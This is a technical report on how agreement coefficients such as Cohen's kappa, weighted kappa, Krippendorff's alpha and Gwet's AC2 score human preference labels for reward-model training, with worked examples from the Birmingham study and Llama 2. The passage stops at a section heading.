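# Partial Credit in Measuring Agreement on Human Preference Labels for AI Training

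## Preference labels and the ways of scoring agreement between annotators

A preference label is an annotator's record of which of two AI responses is better, and sometimes of how much better. Companies that build large language models collect these labels to guide training because nobody has a formula for a helpful or harmless answer, while most people can read two answers and choose one. Annotators often disagree about the same pair of responses, and researchers who publish a set of labels usually report a statistic that measures how much the annotators agreed.

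Some of these statistics are exact-match coefficients, which treat every mismatch as complete disagreement. They penalize "A is slightly better" against "A is much better" as heavily as "A is much better" against "B is much better". Distance-weighted coefficients give partial credit when two labels are close. The same set of labels can score close to random on an exact-match coefficient and close to unanimous on a distance-weighted one, so it matters which coefficient is appropriate for training.

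Annotators can disagree without either making an error. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* that annotators typically get little instruction beyond "which output is better" and must weigh conflicting principles themselves. In their example, a user reports tiredness and trouble concentrating. One response lists frightening diagnoses and urges a visit to the doctor, another recommends the doctor in a soothing tone, and a third simply reassures. An annotator who puts accuracy first and one who puts calming the user first will choose differently, even if both are careful. An agreement coefficient cannot distinguish this kind of conflict from inattention. It can at most measure how much annotators disagree, and the result depends on which coefficient is used.

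### From comparisons to a reward model

The most prominent route from comparisons to a trained model is reinforcement learning from human feedback. An annotator reads a prompt x and two responses, y₁ and y₀, and records the better one. The developer uses many such records to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any response a numerical score r(x, y). As Buyl and colleagues set out, developers commonly assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response depends on the difference between two scores:

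P(y₁ preferred to y₀) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, as measured by cross-entropy. The developer then trains the language model to write responses that score highly, while keeping it close to a reference model.

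The formula also determines which disagreements matter to a plain reward model. If 70% of annotators prefer y₁, the fit on that pair is best when y₁ scores higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With an even split, the fit is best when both responses score the same. The formula does not include strength, meaning how much better the annotator says the preferred response is, so "A is slightly better" and "A is much better" yield the same training example. Two annotators therefore contradict each other in this kind of training if they differ in direction, meaning which response they prefer, but not if they differ only in strength. Some developers add strength to the training objective, which makes differences in strength matter too.

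### Label formats

The simplest format offers two options, A or B. A common variant adds a tie. A strength scale records which response is better and by how much, with options such as "slightly better", "better" and "much better" on each side, with or without a midpoint for ties. When annotators compare more than two responses, they either pick the best one or rank them all. A full ranking of four responses gives six pairwise comparisons, which a developer can use as training data.

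Label formats differ in what could count as partial disagreement. With A-or-B labels, every disagreement is complete. If annotators can also choose "tie", that label lies between the other two, so "A" against "tie" is a milder disagreement than "A" against "B". Strength scales allow many degrees of disagreement. When annotators pick one of several responses, the options have no order, so any distance between two picks has to come from other information, such as how good each response is. Rankings need their own distance measure, such as the number of pairs on which two rankings differ.

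Partial credit on a strength scale also depends on how the labels are numbered. A six-point scale without ties can run from −3 (A much better) through −1 and +1 to +3 (B much better), or simply from 1 to 6. On the signed version, "A slightly" and "B slightly" are two units apart, the same distance as "A slightly" and "A much". On the 1-to-6 version, the two slight labels are only one unit apart, so a reversal of direction gets more credit than a two-step difference in strength on the same side. This is the opposite of what a Bradley-Terry reward model needs, and papers may not report which numbering they used to calculate a coefficient.

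### Exact-match coefficients

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. In their standard survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio give two reasons not to compare it across studies. First, it depends on the number of labels. Two annotators who choose labels at random with equal probabilities will match, on average, on half the items if there are two labels, but on only a third if there are three. Second, percent agreement rises when one label is much more common than the others. If 95% of labels fall into one of two categories, two annotators who label at random in those proportions will match 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance.

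The remedy is to compare observed disagreement with the disagreement that chance would produce. Every coefficient in this section has the same form:

coefficient = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the average disagreement between labels that different annotators gave to the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement expected if they had labelled independently of the item. The value is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for anything worse. Textbooks often write kappa in the equivalent form (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ), which uses agreement instead of disagreement.

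In exact-match coefficients, a pair of labels has a disagreement of 0 if the labels are identical and 1 otherwise, so Dₒ is the share of pairs that differ. The coefficients differ in how they define Dₑ. Let aᵢ be the share of items to which the first annotator gives label i, and bᵢ the share for the second.

Cohen's kappa: Dₑ = 1 − Σ aᵢbᵢ

Scott's pi: Dₑ = 1 − Σ mᵢ², where mᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ) / 2

Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from each annotator's own label frequencies, while Scott's pi pools the labels as if the annotators were interchangeable. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two annotators sort 100 utterances into two categories and agree on 70. One uses the first category 30 times and the other 40 times. Kappa is 1 − 0.30/0.46 = 0.348 and pi is 1 − 0.30/0.455 = 0.341.

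Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any fixed number of annotators per item. Its Dₒ is the share of an item's label pairs that are mismatched, averaged over items. With three annotators and A-or-B labels, a unanimous item has no mismatched pairs and a two-to-one item has two out of three. If A and B are equally common overall, three annotators who are unanimous on half the items get a Fleiss' kappa of 0.33, and three who are unanimous on a quarter get zero. Fleiss' kappa pools everyone's labels to estimate chance, so despite its name it generalises Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa. Artstein and Poesio blame the name for a lot of later confusion.

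Some of the confusion persists in the case of Krippendorff's alpha, a coefficient from content analysis that accepts any number of annotators and tolerates missing labels. Its simplest version, nominal alpha, uses the same 0-or-1 disagreement. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a recent guide to choosing agreement metrics for language data, states that with two annotators and no missing labels nominal alpha is mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa. It is not. Alpha pools the labels as Scott's pi does and then corrects for sample size, because a label cannot form a pair with itself. If n is the total number of labels, the relation is

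1 − α = (1 − π) × (n − 1) / n

so alpha and pi converge as n grows. A small example in Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, makes the point. Two observers, Meg and Owen, label ten items 0 or 1 and match on six. Alpha is 0.095. Cohen's kappa on the same labels is 0.091 and Scott's pi is 0.048 (author's own calculation). With so few labels the size correction is large, and alpha happens to land near kappa.

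On larger samples, the gap between alpha and kappa depends on how much the annotators differ in how often they pick each option. If one annotator picks A in 70 of 100 comparisons, the other picks A in 30, and they match on 60, Cohen's kappa is 0.31 and alpha is 0.20. More data of the same kind would not close this gap. Artstein and Poesio recommend pooled coefficients such as alpha for judging whether a labelling procedure is reproducible. Usually each item in the full dataset gets only one annotator's label, so a systematic difference between annotators threatens the data as much as random error does. Artstein and Poesio add that the two approaches seldom differ by much in practice.

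### Weighted kappa and alpha with distances

The phrase "partial credit" comes from the full title of Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, which promises a "provision for scaled disagreement or partial credit". The change to the formula is small. Each pair of labels i and j gets a distance dᵢⱼ, zero when they are identical, and the distances enter both averages:

Dₒ = Σ pᵢⱼdᵢⱼ and Dₑ = Σ aᵢbⱼdᵢⱼ

where pᵢⱼ is the share of items that the first annotator labels i and the second labels j. If every mismatch has a distance of 1, the result is ordinary kappa.

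Researchers mostly use one of two distances between labels i and j. Linear weights set dᵢⱼ = |i − j| and quadratic weights set dᵢⱼ = (i − j)². Warrens (2011), in *Weighted kappa is higher than Cohen's kappa for tridiagonal agreement tables*, instead writes the weights as credits between 0 and 1, where 1 is a full match. On a scale of k labels, the linear credit is 1 − |i − j| / (k − 1), and the quadratic credit is the same expression with the fraction squared. Both forms give the same coefficient, but credits make it easier to see how much a partial match counts. On a five-point scale, a one-step disagreement gets a credit of 0.75 under linear weights and 0.94 under quadratic weights.

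Krippendorff's alpha also weights disagreements by distance, but it pools all the annotators' labels to estimate the disagreement expected by chance. For interval data, the distance is the squared difference between two values, so interval alpha is close to quadratic kappa whenever the annotators use the scale similarly. Artstein and Poesio trace interval alpha back to the analysis of variance, where it equals 1 minus the ratio of the variance within items to the variance of all labels. The same half-step of annotator noise therefore lowers alpha less when the labels as a whole are widely spread, for instance because many comparisons have a clear winner.

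Ordinal alpha uses a distance that depends on how often annotators use each label. The distance between labels c and k is the number of times annotators used the labels from c through k, minus half the combined uses of c and k, all squared. In Krippendorff's main example, the counts for values 1 to 5 are 9, 13, 10, 5 and 3, so the distance from 1 to 2 is 11² = 121, while the distance from 4 to 5 is only 4² = 16. On a preference scale where most labels are "A slightly" or "B slightly", this rule widens the gap between those two labels. The four observers in the example disagree on only three of the twelve items. Their nominal alpha is 0.743, their ordinal alpha 0.815 and their interval alpha 0.849. Gwet's AC2 is also a weighted coefficient, but it estimates chance agreement differently.

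### What partial credit can and cannot change

With only two labels, partial credit has no effect. The only possible mismatches are A against B and B against A. Give both the distance w. Then

Dₒ = w(p₁₂ + p₂₁) and Dₑ = w(a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)

and w cancels from the ratio. Linear, quadratic and any other symmetric weights all return ordinary kappa, as Warrens (2013), in *Weighted Kappas for 3 × 3 Tables*, also notes. The argument carries over to alpha, where the nominal, ordinal and interval versions coincide on two labels for the same reason. (Cohen did permit different penalties for the two directions of mismatch, but with interchangeable annotators there is no ground for that.) If a study of A-or-B labels reports a weighted coefficient that is higher than an unweighted one, the difference must come from the estimate of chance or from different data. It cannot come from credit for near misses.

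With three or more labels the weights do matter, though not always in the direction that "credit" suggests. Let g be the average distance among the mismatches that the annotators actually produced, and h the average distance among the mismatches that chance would produce. The weighted Dₒ is the exact-match Dₒ times g, and the weighted Dₑ is the exact-match Dₑ times h. It follows that

1 − κ(weighted) = (1 − κ) × g / h

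Giving partial credit for near misses raises observed agreement, but it also raises expected agreement, because random labelling produces near misses too. Weighting therefore raises kappa when the annotators' mismatched labels are closer together, on average, than labels mismatched by chance. It lowers kappa when they are further apart, and otherwise doesn't change it.

Warrens's 2011 paper includes a table of 324 photographs of irises that two readers sorted into five colour grades. Quadratic weights raise observed agreement from 0.843 to 0.989, expected agreement from 0.229 to 0.682, and kappa from 0.796 to 0.965. All but two of the 51 mismatches are between neighbouring grades. Warrens proves that weighted kappa must exceed ordinary kappa if every mismatch is between neighbouring grades and the weights give less credit to wider mismatches.

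Partial credit lowers the score in Cohen's own example, which comes from the article that introduced partial credit. R Documentation's *Find Cohen's kappa and weighted kappa coefficients for correlation of two raters* reproduces his three-category table, in which the penalties for the three kinds of mismatch are 1, 3 and 6. Cohen reported an unweighted kappa of 0.492 and a weighted kappa of 0.348. Converted into credits, the weights raise observed agreement from 0.70 to 0.85, but they raise expected agreement much more, from 0.41 to 0.77 (author's own calculation). The average penalty is 3.0 among the actual mismatches and 2.3 among those expected by chance.

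Warrens's 2013 paper shows when linear and quadratic weights raise kappa for labels of the form A, tie or B. The condition compares reversals, where one annotator chose A and the other B, with disagreements where one chose a tie and the other a side. For each kind, it uses the share of items observed divided by the share expected by chance. The weights raise kappa exactly when this ratio is smaller for reversals. Warrens reports that ordinal scales almost always meet this condition and that the only published exception he found was a table of Cohen's. But his other examples are medical classifications, such as scores for recovery and disability, where people rarely confuse the extremes. That is less certain for preference labels, because two annotators may agree that one response is far better than the other and still disagree about which one it is.

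### A case in which partial credit exposes consensus

Suppose two annotators use the six-point scale from −3 to +3 without ties. They always pick the same side, half the time A and half the time B, but each chooses strength 1, 2 or 3 at random. They match exactly on one item in three. By chance they would match on one in six, so exact-match kappa is 1 − (2/3)/(5/6) = 0.20.

Quadratic kappa uses the squared difference between labels, which averages 4/3 for two random strengths on the same side. For two labels drawn at random from the whole scale, the average is 28/3, since half of such pairs fall on opposite sides. Quadratic kappa is therefore 1 − (4/3)/(28/3) = 0.86. Direction-only kappa, which discards strength before comparing the labels, is 1.

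For a plain Bradley-Terry reward model, these annotators agree completely, so the exact-match figure of 0.20 badly understates their agreement. Partial credit corrects most of the error. The table compares them with a second pair of annotators, who always choose the same strength but pick sides independently and at random.

| Coefficient | Same side, random strength | Same strength, random side |
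|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 33% | 50% |
| Exact-match kappa | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Linear kappa, labels −3 to +3 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Quadratic kappa, labels −3 to +3 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Quadratic kappa, labels 1 to 6 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| Direction-only kappa | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Exact-match kappa scores the second pair of annotators higher than the first, even though the second pair's labels would give a reward model no information about which response to favour. Linear weights correct the order but still credit the second pair with some agreement, while quadratic weights reduce its score to zero. Renumbering the labels from 1 to 6 lowers the first pair's score by nine points, although the judgments are unchanged.

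In this artificial case, direction-only kappa is the most informative figure, and it requires no choice of weights. However, it always ignores how strong each preference is. Two annotators who slightly prefer opposite responses count as disagreeing just as much as two who strongly prefer opposite responses, though only the second case suggests a serious conflict. Researchers also have to decide whether to drop ties or keep them as a third label before computing kappa, which can change the result.

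### Thresholds

Readers usually judge whether a coefficient is high enough by one of two conventions. Landis and Koch proposed in 1977 that values up to 0.2 show slight agreement, up to 0.4 fair, up to 0.6 moderate, up to 0.8 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. These divisions are based on opinion, not evidence. Under Krippendorff's stricter convention, data are reliable at 0.8 or above and support only tentative conclusions from 0.667 to 0.8. According to Artstein and Poesio, he later described even 0.8 as "a pretty low standard".

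Neither convention transfers from one coefficient to another. For the annotators who always pick the same side, the same labels score 0.20 on exact-match kappa (the boundary between slight and fair), 0.77 on linear kappa (substantial) and 0.86 on quadratic kappa (almost perfect). By Krippendorff's standard, those scores would make the labels unusable, fit for tentative conclusions and reliable, respectively. Warrens concludes that the weighted kappas measure the same thing "but to a different extent", and that they cannot share one set of guidelines. Artstein and Poesio, who favour weighted coefficients for many tasks, concede that the choice of weights makes it harder still to say when a value is high enough. To be meaningful, a cut-off would have to specify at least the coefficient, the distance and the number of labels.

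Sampling error can also make it unclear which band a kappa value belongs in. In one of Warrens's tables, which cross-classifies 200 psychiatric diagnoses, kappa is 0.429 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.323 to 0.534, which includes values in both the "fair" and "moderate" bands. With quadratic weights, kappa is 0.567 and the interval is about as wide. James advises researchers to report such intervals and cites work by Wong and colleagues. They consider fixed thresholds too rigid for subjective tasks and would instead judge agreement against a replication of the labelling.

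A reliability threshold may also not be the right test for training data. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which agreement coefficients poorly predicted the success of machine learning. A model could learn well from very noisy labels if the disagreements had no pattern, but systematic disagreements could lead it astray even when agreement was high. Artstein and Poesio reply that measuring agreement also serves to show that the labels capture something real. Both points apply to preference labels. Random mistakes about which response is better make a reward model less certain, but they don't pull it towards any particular view. A minority that consistently prefers the opposite kind of response can pull the model towards its view, even when the overall coefficient looks acceptable.

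## The Birmingham study: one set of comparisons scored with and without partial credit

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) of the University of Birmingham scored a single set of human comparisons in several ways. They took 720 items from Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences, each a conversation with two alternative responses. They recruited 33 students as annotators and assigned two to each item. The students judged every item twice, once by rating each response on its own and once by comparing the two responses, where they could answer "no preference".

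The two annotators gave the same label on 59% of the comparisons, which Dsouza and Kovatchev call strict agreement. They also report a "soft" agreement of 0.81, which counts "no preference" as a match for any label, so the annotators disagree only when they choose opposite responses. Weighted kappa was 0.40 for direction alone and 0.43 when the labels included strength. Agreement on the single ratings was similar, and Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that comparisons produce better data than single ratings.

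A reader who saw only one of the two scores would think the annotators nearly unanimous at 0.81 or divided at 0.40. Most of the gap comes from the correction for chance. Generosity towards near misses cannot explain all of it, because weighted kappa also gives partial credit, though soft agreement gives it in its most generous form.

### Rebuilding the table of labels

The published figures are enough to rebuild most of the table that cross-classifies the two annotators' labels. Response A received 43% of the labels, response B 37%, and "no preference" 20%. The rebuilt table and every coefficient derived from it below are this report's calculations.

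Strict agreement of 0.59 means that the annotators' labels differed on 41% of items. Soft agreement of 0.81 means that they chose opposite responses on 19% of items. On the other 22%, one annotator must have chosen a response while the other had no preference. Those items contribute 22 "no preference" labels per 100 items. "No preference" makes up 20% of all labels, or 40 per 100 items, so the other 18 must come from nine items on which both annotators had no preference. That leaves 50 items in 100 on which both chose the same response.

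| | Second annotator: A | Second: no preference | Second: B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: A | 27.5% | 6% | 9.5% | 43% |
| First: no preference | 6% | 9% | 5% | 20% |
| First: B | 9.5% | 5% | 22.5% | 37% |
| Total | 43% | 20% | 37% | 100% |

The table is symmetric because "first" and "second" are arbitrary when different pairs of students label different items. The 22% of mixed items are assumed to divide into 12% with an A and 10% with a B, roughly in proportion to how often the students chose each response. A different split would change the individual cells but none of the four coefficients that follow.

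### Four coefficients from one table

If two annotators labelled at random in these proportions, they would choose opposite responses (a reversal) on 2 × 0.43 × 0.37 = 31.8% of items. One would choose a side while the other had no preference (a near miss) on 2 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 32%. Warrens shows that for three ordered labels, exact-match, linear and quadratic kappa differ only in how heavily they penalise reversals relative to near misses. If a near miss has a penalty of 1, a reversal has a penalty of 1 in exact-match kappa, 2 in linear kappa and 4 in quadratic kappa. Soft agreement corresponds to a penalty of 0 for near misses and 1 for reversals.

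| Coefficient | Observed disagreement | Expected by chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match kappa | 0.22 + 0.19 = 0.41 | 0.320 + 0.318 = 0.638 | 0.358 |
| Linear kappa | 0.22 + 2 × 0.19 = 0.60 | 0.320 + 2 × 0.318 = 0.956 | 0.373 |
| Quadratic kappa | 0.22 + 4 × 0.19 = 0.98 | 0.320 + 4 × 0.318 = 1.593 | 0.385 |
| Soft agreement, corrected for chance | 0.19 | 0.318 | 0.403 |

Partial credit therefore raises kappa by 0.015 to 0.045. The soft version's value, 0.403, is the upper limit for any weights that treat the two sides alike and count a reversal as at least as bad as a near miss. Kappa approaches this limit as the penalty for a reversal grows without bound relative to the penalty for a near miss. The four results differ by less than the sampling error. With 720 items, a simple large-sample formula gives exact-match kappa a 95% interval from about 0.30 to 0.41, which contains all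 four.

The published weighted kappa of 0.40 is slightly higher than the rebuilt quadratic value, possibly because of rounding. If the unrounded strict and soft agreement were just under 0.595 and 0.815, quadratic kappa would be 0.397, which rounds to 0.40.

Correcting soft agreement for chance cuts it by half, because random labelling would already produce a soft agreement of 0.68. "No preference" counts as a match with any label, so chance agreement rises as annotators use it more often. If half of all labels were "no preference" and the rest were evenly divided between A and B, two people labelling at random would reach 0.875. A developer could therefore raise soft agreement by encouraging annotators to choose "no preference" when in doubt. The uncorrected figure is still useful for showing how often two annotators flatly contradict each other, which here happened on about 137 of the 720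 items.

The items on which both annotators took a side matter most for a reward model trained only on comparisons with a winner. They make up 69% of the total, and the annotators chose the same response on 72% of them (50/69). Direction-only kappa on these items is between 0.41 and 0.45, depending on how the mixed items divide. The annotators chose opposite responses on the other 28%. If every comparison were equally hard and annotators erred independently, that rate would mean that about one label in six differs from the usual choice.

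### Why the gain is so small

Weighting raises kappa when near misses are more common, relative to chance, than reversals. In the Birmingham data, near misses occur at 0.22/0.32 = 0.69 of the chance rate and reversals at 0.19/0.318 = 0.60. Relative to chance, then, reversals, where two students had opposite preferences, were only slightly rarer than near misses, where only one of them had a preference.

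The annotators could have had a much stronger consensus with the same strict agreement. Suppose the label shares and the 59% strict agreement stay as they are, but only 5% of items are reversals and 36% are near misses. Exact-match kappa would still be 0.358, but linear kappa would be 0.52, quadratic kappa 0.65 and soft agreement 0.95, or 0.84 after correction. Partial credit therefore had a small effect in this study because of how the annotators disagreed, not because the formulas limit its effect.

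*The Dependence of Chance-Corrected Weighted Agreement Coefficients on the Power Parameter* (van Oest, 2023) extends the comparison of rates to any number of labels and annotators. The penalty for a mismatch is the distance between the two labels, divided by the greatest possible distance and raised to a power γ. The weights are linear at γ = 1 and quadratic at γ = 2. As γ approaches zero, the penalty for every mismatch approaches the full penalty, and the coefficient approaches exact-match kappa. The rate at which the coefficient changes with γ is a weighted sum over all pairs of distances. Each term compares how common the shorter and longer distances are relative to chance. With three labels, there are only two possible distances between mismatched labels, so there is only one comparison. For the Birmingham table at γ = 1, van Oest's formula gives a slope of 0.014 (author's own calculation),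 close to the actual rise of 0.012 from linear to quadratic weights.

Van Oest recommends a large γ if only major disagreements are a problem and a small one if even minor disagreements are serious. He also wants researchers to choose the weights before they collect data, because they could abuse lenient weights to inflate scores. He cites a comparison of 20 published tables in which quadratic weights gave a higher value than linear weights in 19. In the Birmingham study, the choice of weights would hardly have changed the conclusion, but nobody could have known that in advance.

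### What quadratic weights measure

Fleiss and Cohen showed in 1973 that quadratic kappa can be interpreted as an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in labels that comes from differences between items. In the Birmingham data, coding A as −1, "no preference" as 0 and B as +1 gives a total variance of 0.796. The average squared difference between two labels for the same item is 0.98, and half of that, 0.49, is the variance within items. The share that comes from differences between items is therefore 1 − 0.49/0.796 = 0.385, which is the quadratic kappa in the table. So about 38% of the variation in the labels reflects something about the responses that both annotators registered, and the other 62% depends on who was labelling.

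This interpretation makes quadratic kappa attractive, but it leads to results that Warrens considers damaging in *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa* (2012). He proves that when the number of labels is odd and one annotator uses the scale symmetrically, quadratic kappa does not depend on how often both annotators choose the middle label. In one of his examples, three tables differ only in the centre cell, which holds 0, 21 and 71 items. Percent agreement rises from 45% to 68% to 84% and linear kappa from 0.34 to 0.48 to 0.54, while quadratic kappa stays at 0.50.

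The students chose A 43% of the time and B 37%, which is close to symmetric, and their middle label is "no preference", so the theorem nearly applies. About 65 of the 720 items in the rebuilt table have two "no preference" labels. Deleting those items lowers exact-match kappa from 0.358 to 0.245 and linear kappa from 0.373 to 0.328, but quadratic kappa only from 0.385 to 0.384. Soft agreement corrected for chance rises from 0.403 to 0.457, which means that agreement that neither response is better lowers this coefficient.

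In his second theorem, Warrens shows that quadratic kappa with three labels is zero whenever one annotator uses the two end labels equally often and the other gives those two groups of items the same number of each label. With more than three labels, the same must hold for each pair of labels equally far from the middle. In one of his tables, two raters agree on 20 of 30 items, 17 of them in the middle category. Exact-match kappa is 0.32 and quadratic kappa is 0. Warrens treats this as a failure because the raters clearly agree on many items. It would be less clearly a failure if the labels were A, "no preference" and B. The raters both took a side on six items and matched on three, the rate expected from coin tosses. The sides they chose would therefore give a reward model no information about whether A or B is preferred, and a coefficient of zero correctly reflects that.

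Warrens recommends linear weights for reporting a single figure on an ordinal scale. For preference labels, the better choice depends on what the developer does with "no preference". A developer who discards those items loses little by using a coefficient that ignores agreement on them. Linear kappa counts that agreement, which matters if the developer uses those items to train the reward model to give the two responses equal scores.

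### What happens when the scale gets longer

The students' weighted kappa rose from 0.40 to 0.43 when strength was included. The two values come from scales with different numbers of categories, so the rise may not mean that annotators agree slightly better about strength than about direction. Brenner and Kliebsch (1996), in *Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories*, found that quadratic kappa tends to increase with the number of categories under a wide range of conditions. Linear kappa appeared less sensitive to the number of categories.

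The same opinions can produce different kappas depending on the scale and the weights, as an idealised case shows. Suppose two annotators each form an impression of how much better one response is, and that these impressions are normally distributed and correlate at 0.5. If the annotators record only which response is better, kappa is 0.33 with any symmetric weights. If they record their impressions on a very fine scale, quadratic kappa approaches 0.50, linear kappa approaches 0.29 and exact-match kappa approaches zero (author's own calculation).

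A longer scale alone could therefore easily produce a rise of three hundredths. The rise does suggest that the students shared some sense of when a preference was strong, though the two coefficients don't show how much. If three strengths had been equally common and each annotator had picked among them at random, quadratic kappa would have fallen from 0.40 to about 0.34.

### The case for weighting

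Partial credit has made a much larger difference in other annotation tasks. In *Weighted Krippendorff's alpha is a more reliable metrics for multi-coders ordinal annotations*, Antoine, Villaneau and Lefeuvre (2014) asked 25 people to rate the emotion in 230 sentences from French fairy tales and the opinion in 183 sentences from film reviews, both on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. The researchers then merged the labels into negative, neutral and positive, and calculated each coefficient with five labels and with three.

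| Task and coefficient | Three labels | Five labels |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, exact-match alpha | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Emotion, distance-weighted alpha | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Opinion, exact-match alpha | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Opinion, distance-weighted alpha | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Exact-match alpha fell by 0.12 or 0.13 when the scale had five labels, because people who agreed that a sentence was negative often disagreed about how negative. Weighted alpha stayed the same or rose slightly, and it depended less on who did the labelling. When Antoine and colleagues recalculated the coefficients for every possible group of ten annotators on the five-point opinion task, exact-match alpha varied between groups by 4.1% of its average value, and weighted alpha by 1.7%. They conclude that weighted alpha is preferable whenever several people label on an ordinal scale.

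Exact-match agreement was similar in the three-label emotion task (0.41) and the Birmingham study (0.36), but weighting added 0.16 in the emotion task and less than 0.03 in Birmingham. Weighting added more in the emotion task because reversals were rarer relative to chance. Two annotators put the same sentence on opposite sides of neutral between 4% and 5% of the time, when chance would produce 18% or 19% (author's own calculation from the published label shares and coefficients, assuming squared distances). That is about a quarter of the chance rate, while the Birmingham students reversed each other at 60% of the chance rate. People seldom read a cheerful sentence as sad, but they often prefer opposite responses because a response can be better in one respect and worse in another.

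Two cautions apply to the argument for weighting. First, Antoine and colleagues say that their experiments do not establish what value of alpha would make labels trustworthy. They suggest checking how many majority labels would change if a smaller group had done the work. For three-label emotion ratings, they expect about 8% of the majority labels to be wrong with ten annotators. This check is impossible with two annotators, as in Birmingham, because there is no majority when two people disagree. Second, Antoine and colleagues cite Brenner and Kliebsch for the view that reliability estimates fall as categories are added. The exact-match figures in the table do fall, but Brenner and Kliebsch found that quadratic kappa rises, and the increase from 0.75 to 0.80 on the opinion task is consistent with that finding.

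The Birmingham figures also support Artstein and Poesio's warning that weighted coefficients are harder to interpret. A weighted kappa of 0.40 could come from annotators who agree on which response is better but differ widely on how much better, or from annotators who often prefer opposite responses. Only the reversal rate, which Dsouza and Kovatchev's soft agreement provides, shows that the second explanation is closer to the truth.

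### Agreement with oneself

Because the students judged each item in both formats, Dsouza and Kovatchev could also check whether each student's ratings matched that student's direct comparisons. A student who rated response A above response B should also prefer A in the direct comparison. The students were only moderately consistent. When Dsouza and Kovatchev filtered for items that were ambiguous across formats and annotators, they found very few, so such items do not explain the inconsistency.

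This affects what counts as good agreement between two people. A label can be treated as the sum of three parts: a judgment that annotators share, a stable personal taste, and noise. Two labels from one person share the first two parts, but labels from two people share only the first. Agreement between people should therefore be no higher than a person's agreement with their own earlier labels, even if that is well below 1. If, for illustration, a student who repeated the task agreed with their earlier labels at a quadratic kappa of 0.55, the rebuilt value of 0.385 between students would be 70% of the maximum, and two students would share most of their stable judgment.

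Consistency across formats is an imperfect estimate of that ceiling, however, and probably too low. A student may give two good responses the same rating and still prefer one when they appear side by side. The rating scale is too coarse to record that preference, so the student's answers look inconsistent. Changing the format may also change what people attend to, because a direct comparison draws attention to the differences between responses. To measure the ceiling properly, researchers would need the same annotators to repeat the same comparisons after enough time had passed for them to forget their first answers.

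A low ceiling is a reason not to blame the students for falling short of perfect agreement, but it does not make their labels more informative to a reward model, which learns from the labels as recorded, noise included. If much of the disagreement is noise within each person's judgments, collecting more labels per comparison would help average it out. If most of it is stable personal taste, more labels would show how opinion divides but would not remove the division. The Birmingham study cannot cleanly separate these two possibilities because it used two annotators per item and changed the format between an annotator's two judgments.

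## Llama 2: a weighted coefficient with a different correction for chance

In 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a family of language models that anyone could download, with a long account of how its researchers had collected human judgments. The models are now several generations old, but the account, *Llama 2*, is still useful because it includes agreement figures for comparisons of chatbot responses. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) noted that few such figures were public for tasks this subjective.

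To compare Llama 2 with rivals such as ChatGPT and Falcon, Touvron and colleagues collected about 4,000 prompts, some single questions and others longer conversations. Annotators saw two models' responses side by side in random order and chose one of seven labels, from "A is much better" through "About the same" to "B is much better". Three annotators judged each pair of responses. Gwet's AC2 ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, depending on which two models the annotators were comparing. The researchers chose AC2 because they found it "the most stable metric across different measurement scenarios".

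Like weighted kappa, AC2 gives partial credit for near misses, but it estimates chance agreement so differently that the same credit can raise kappa and lower AC2.

### How kappa can be low when agreement is high

The statistician Kilem Gwet designed his coefficients to solve a problem that arises when most labels fall in one category. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives an example in which two raters decide whether each of 125 people has some trait. Both say yes for 118 people, and they disagree on the other seven. They agree on 94.4% of cases, yet Scott's pi is −0.03, because nearly every label is a yes, which raises the agreement expected by chance to 94.6%. Cohen's kappa behaves the same way, so the problem is known as the kappa paradox.

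Gwet considers a negative score absurd for raters who agree so often. A defender of kappa could reply that the raters never agreed on who lacks the trait, so their labels are no evidence that they can tell the two groups apart.

### How AC1 and AC2 estimate chance

Gwet argues that kappa overestimates chance agreement because it treats every label as a possible guess. In his model, a rater either knows the right category or guesses, with equal probability for each of two categories. Raters can agree by chance only on items where at least one of them guesses, and on those items they agree half the time. Nobody can observe how many such items there are, so Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the raters use the two labels:

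share of items with a guess ≈ 4p(1 − p)

where p is the share of labels in the first category. An even split gives 1, the value for pure guessing, and very lopsided labels give a value near 0. Chance agreement is half of this, or 2p(1 − p). In the example it is 0.054, so AC1, the exact-match version of the coefficient, is (0.944 − 0.054) / (1 − 0.054) = 0.94.

For q labels, where πₖ is the share of all labels in category k, the formula becomes

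AC1 chance agreement = Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ) / (q − 1)

The sum in this formula is also the chance disagreement in Scott's pi, so with two labels, AC1's chance agreement equals pi's chance disagreement. The two coefficients are equal when the labels split evenly and differ more as one label becomes dominant. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that AC1's chance agreement can never exceed 0.5.

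AC2 is the weighted version. Its observed agreement includes partial credit in the same way as weighted kappa's. For chance agreement, Gwet (2015), in *On Krippendorff’s Alpha Coefficient*, gives

AC2 chance agreement = T × Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ) / (q(q − 1))

where T is the sum of the credits for all q × q combinations of two labels. Without partial credit, T equals q and AC2 is the same as AC1.

### Why partial credit lowers AC2 in the Birmingham study

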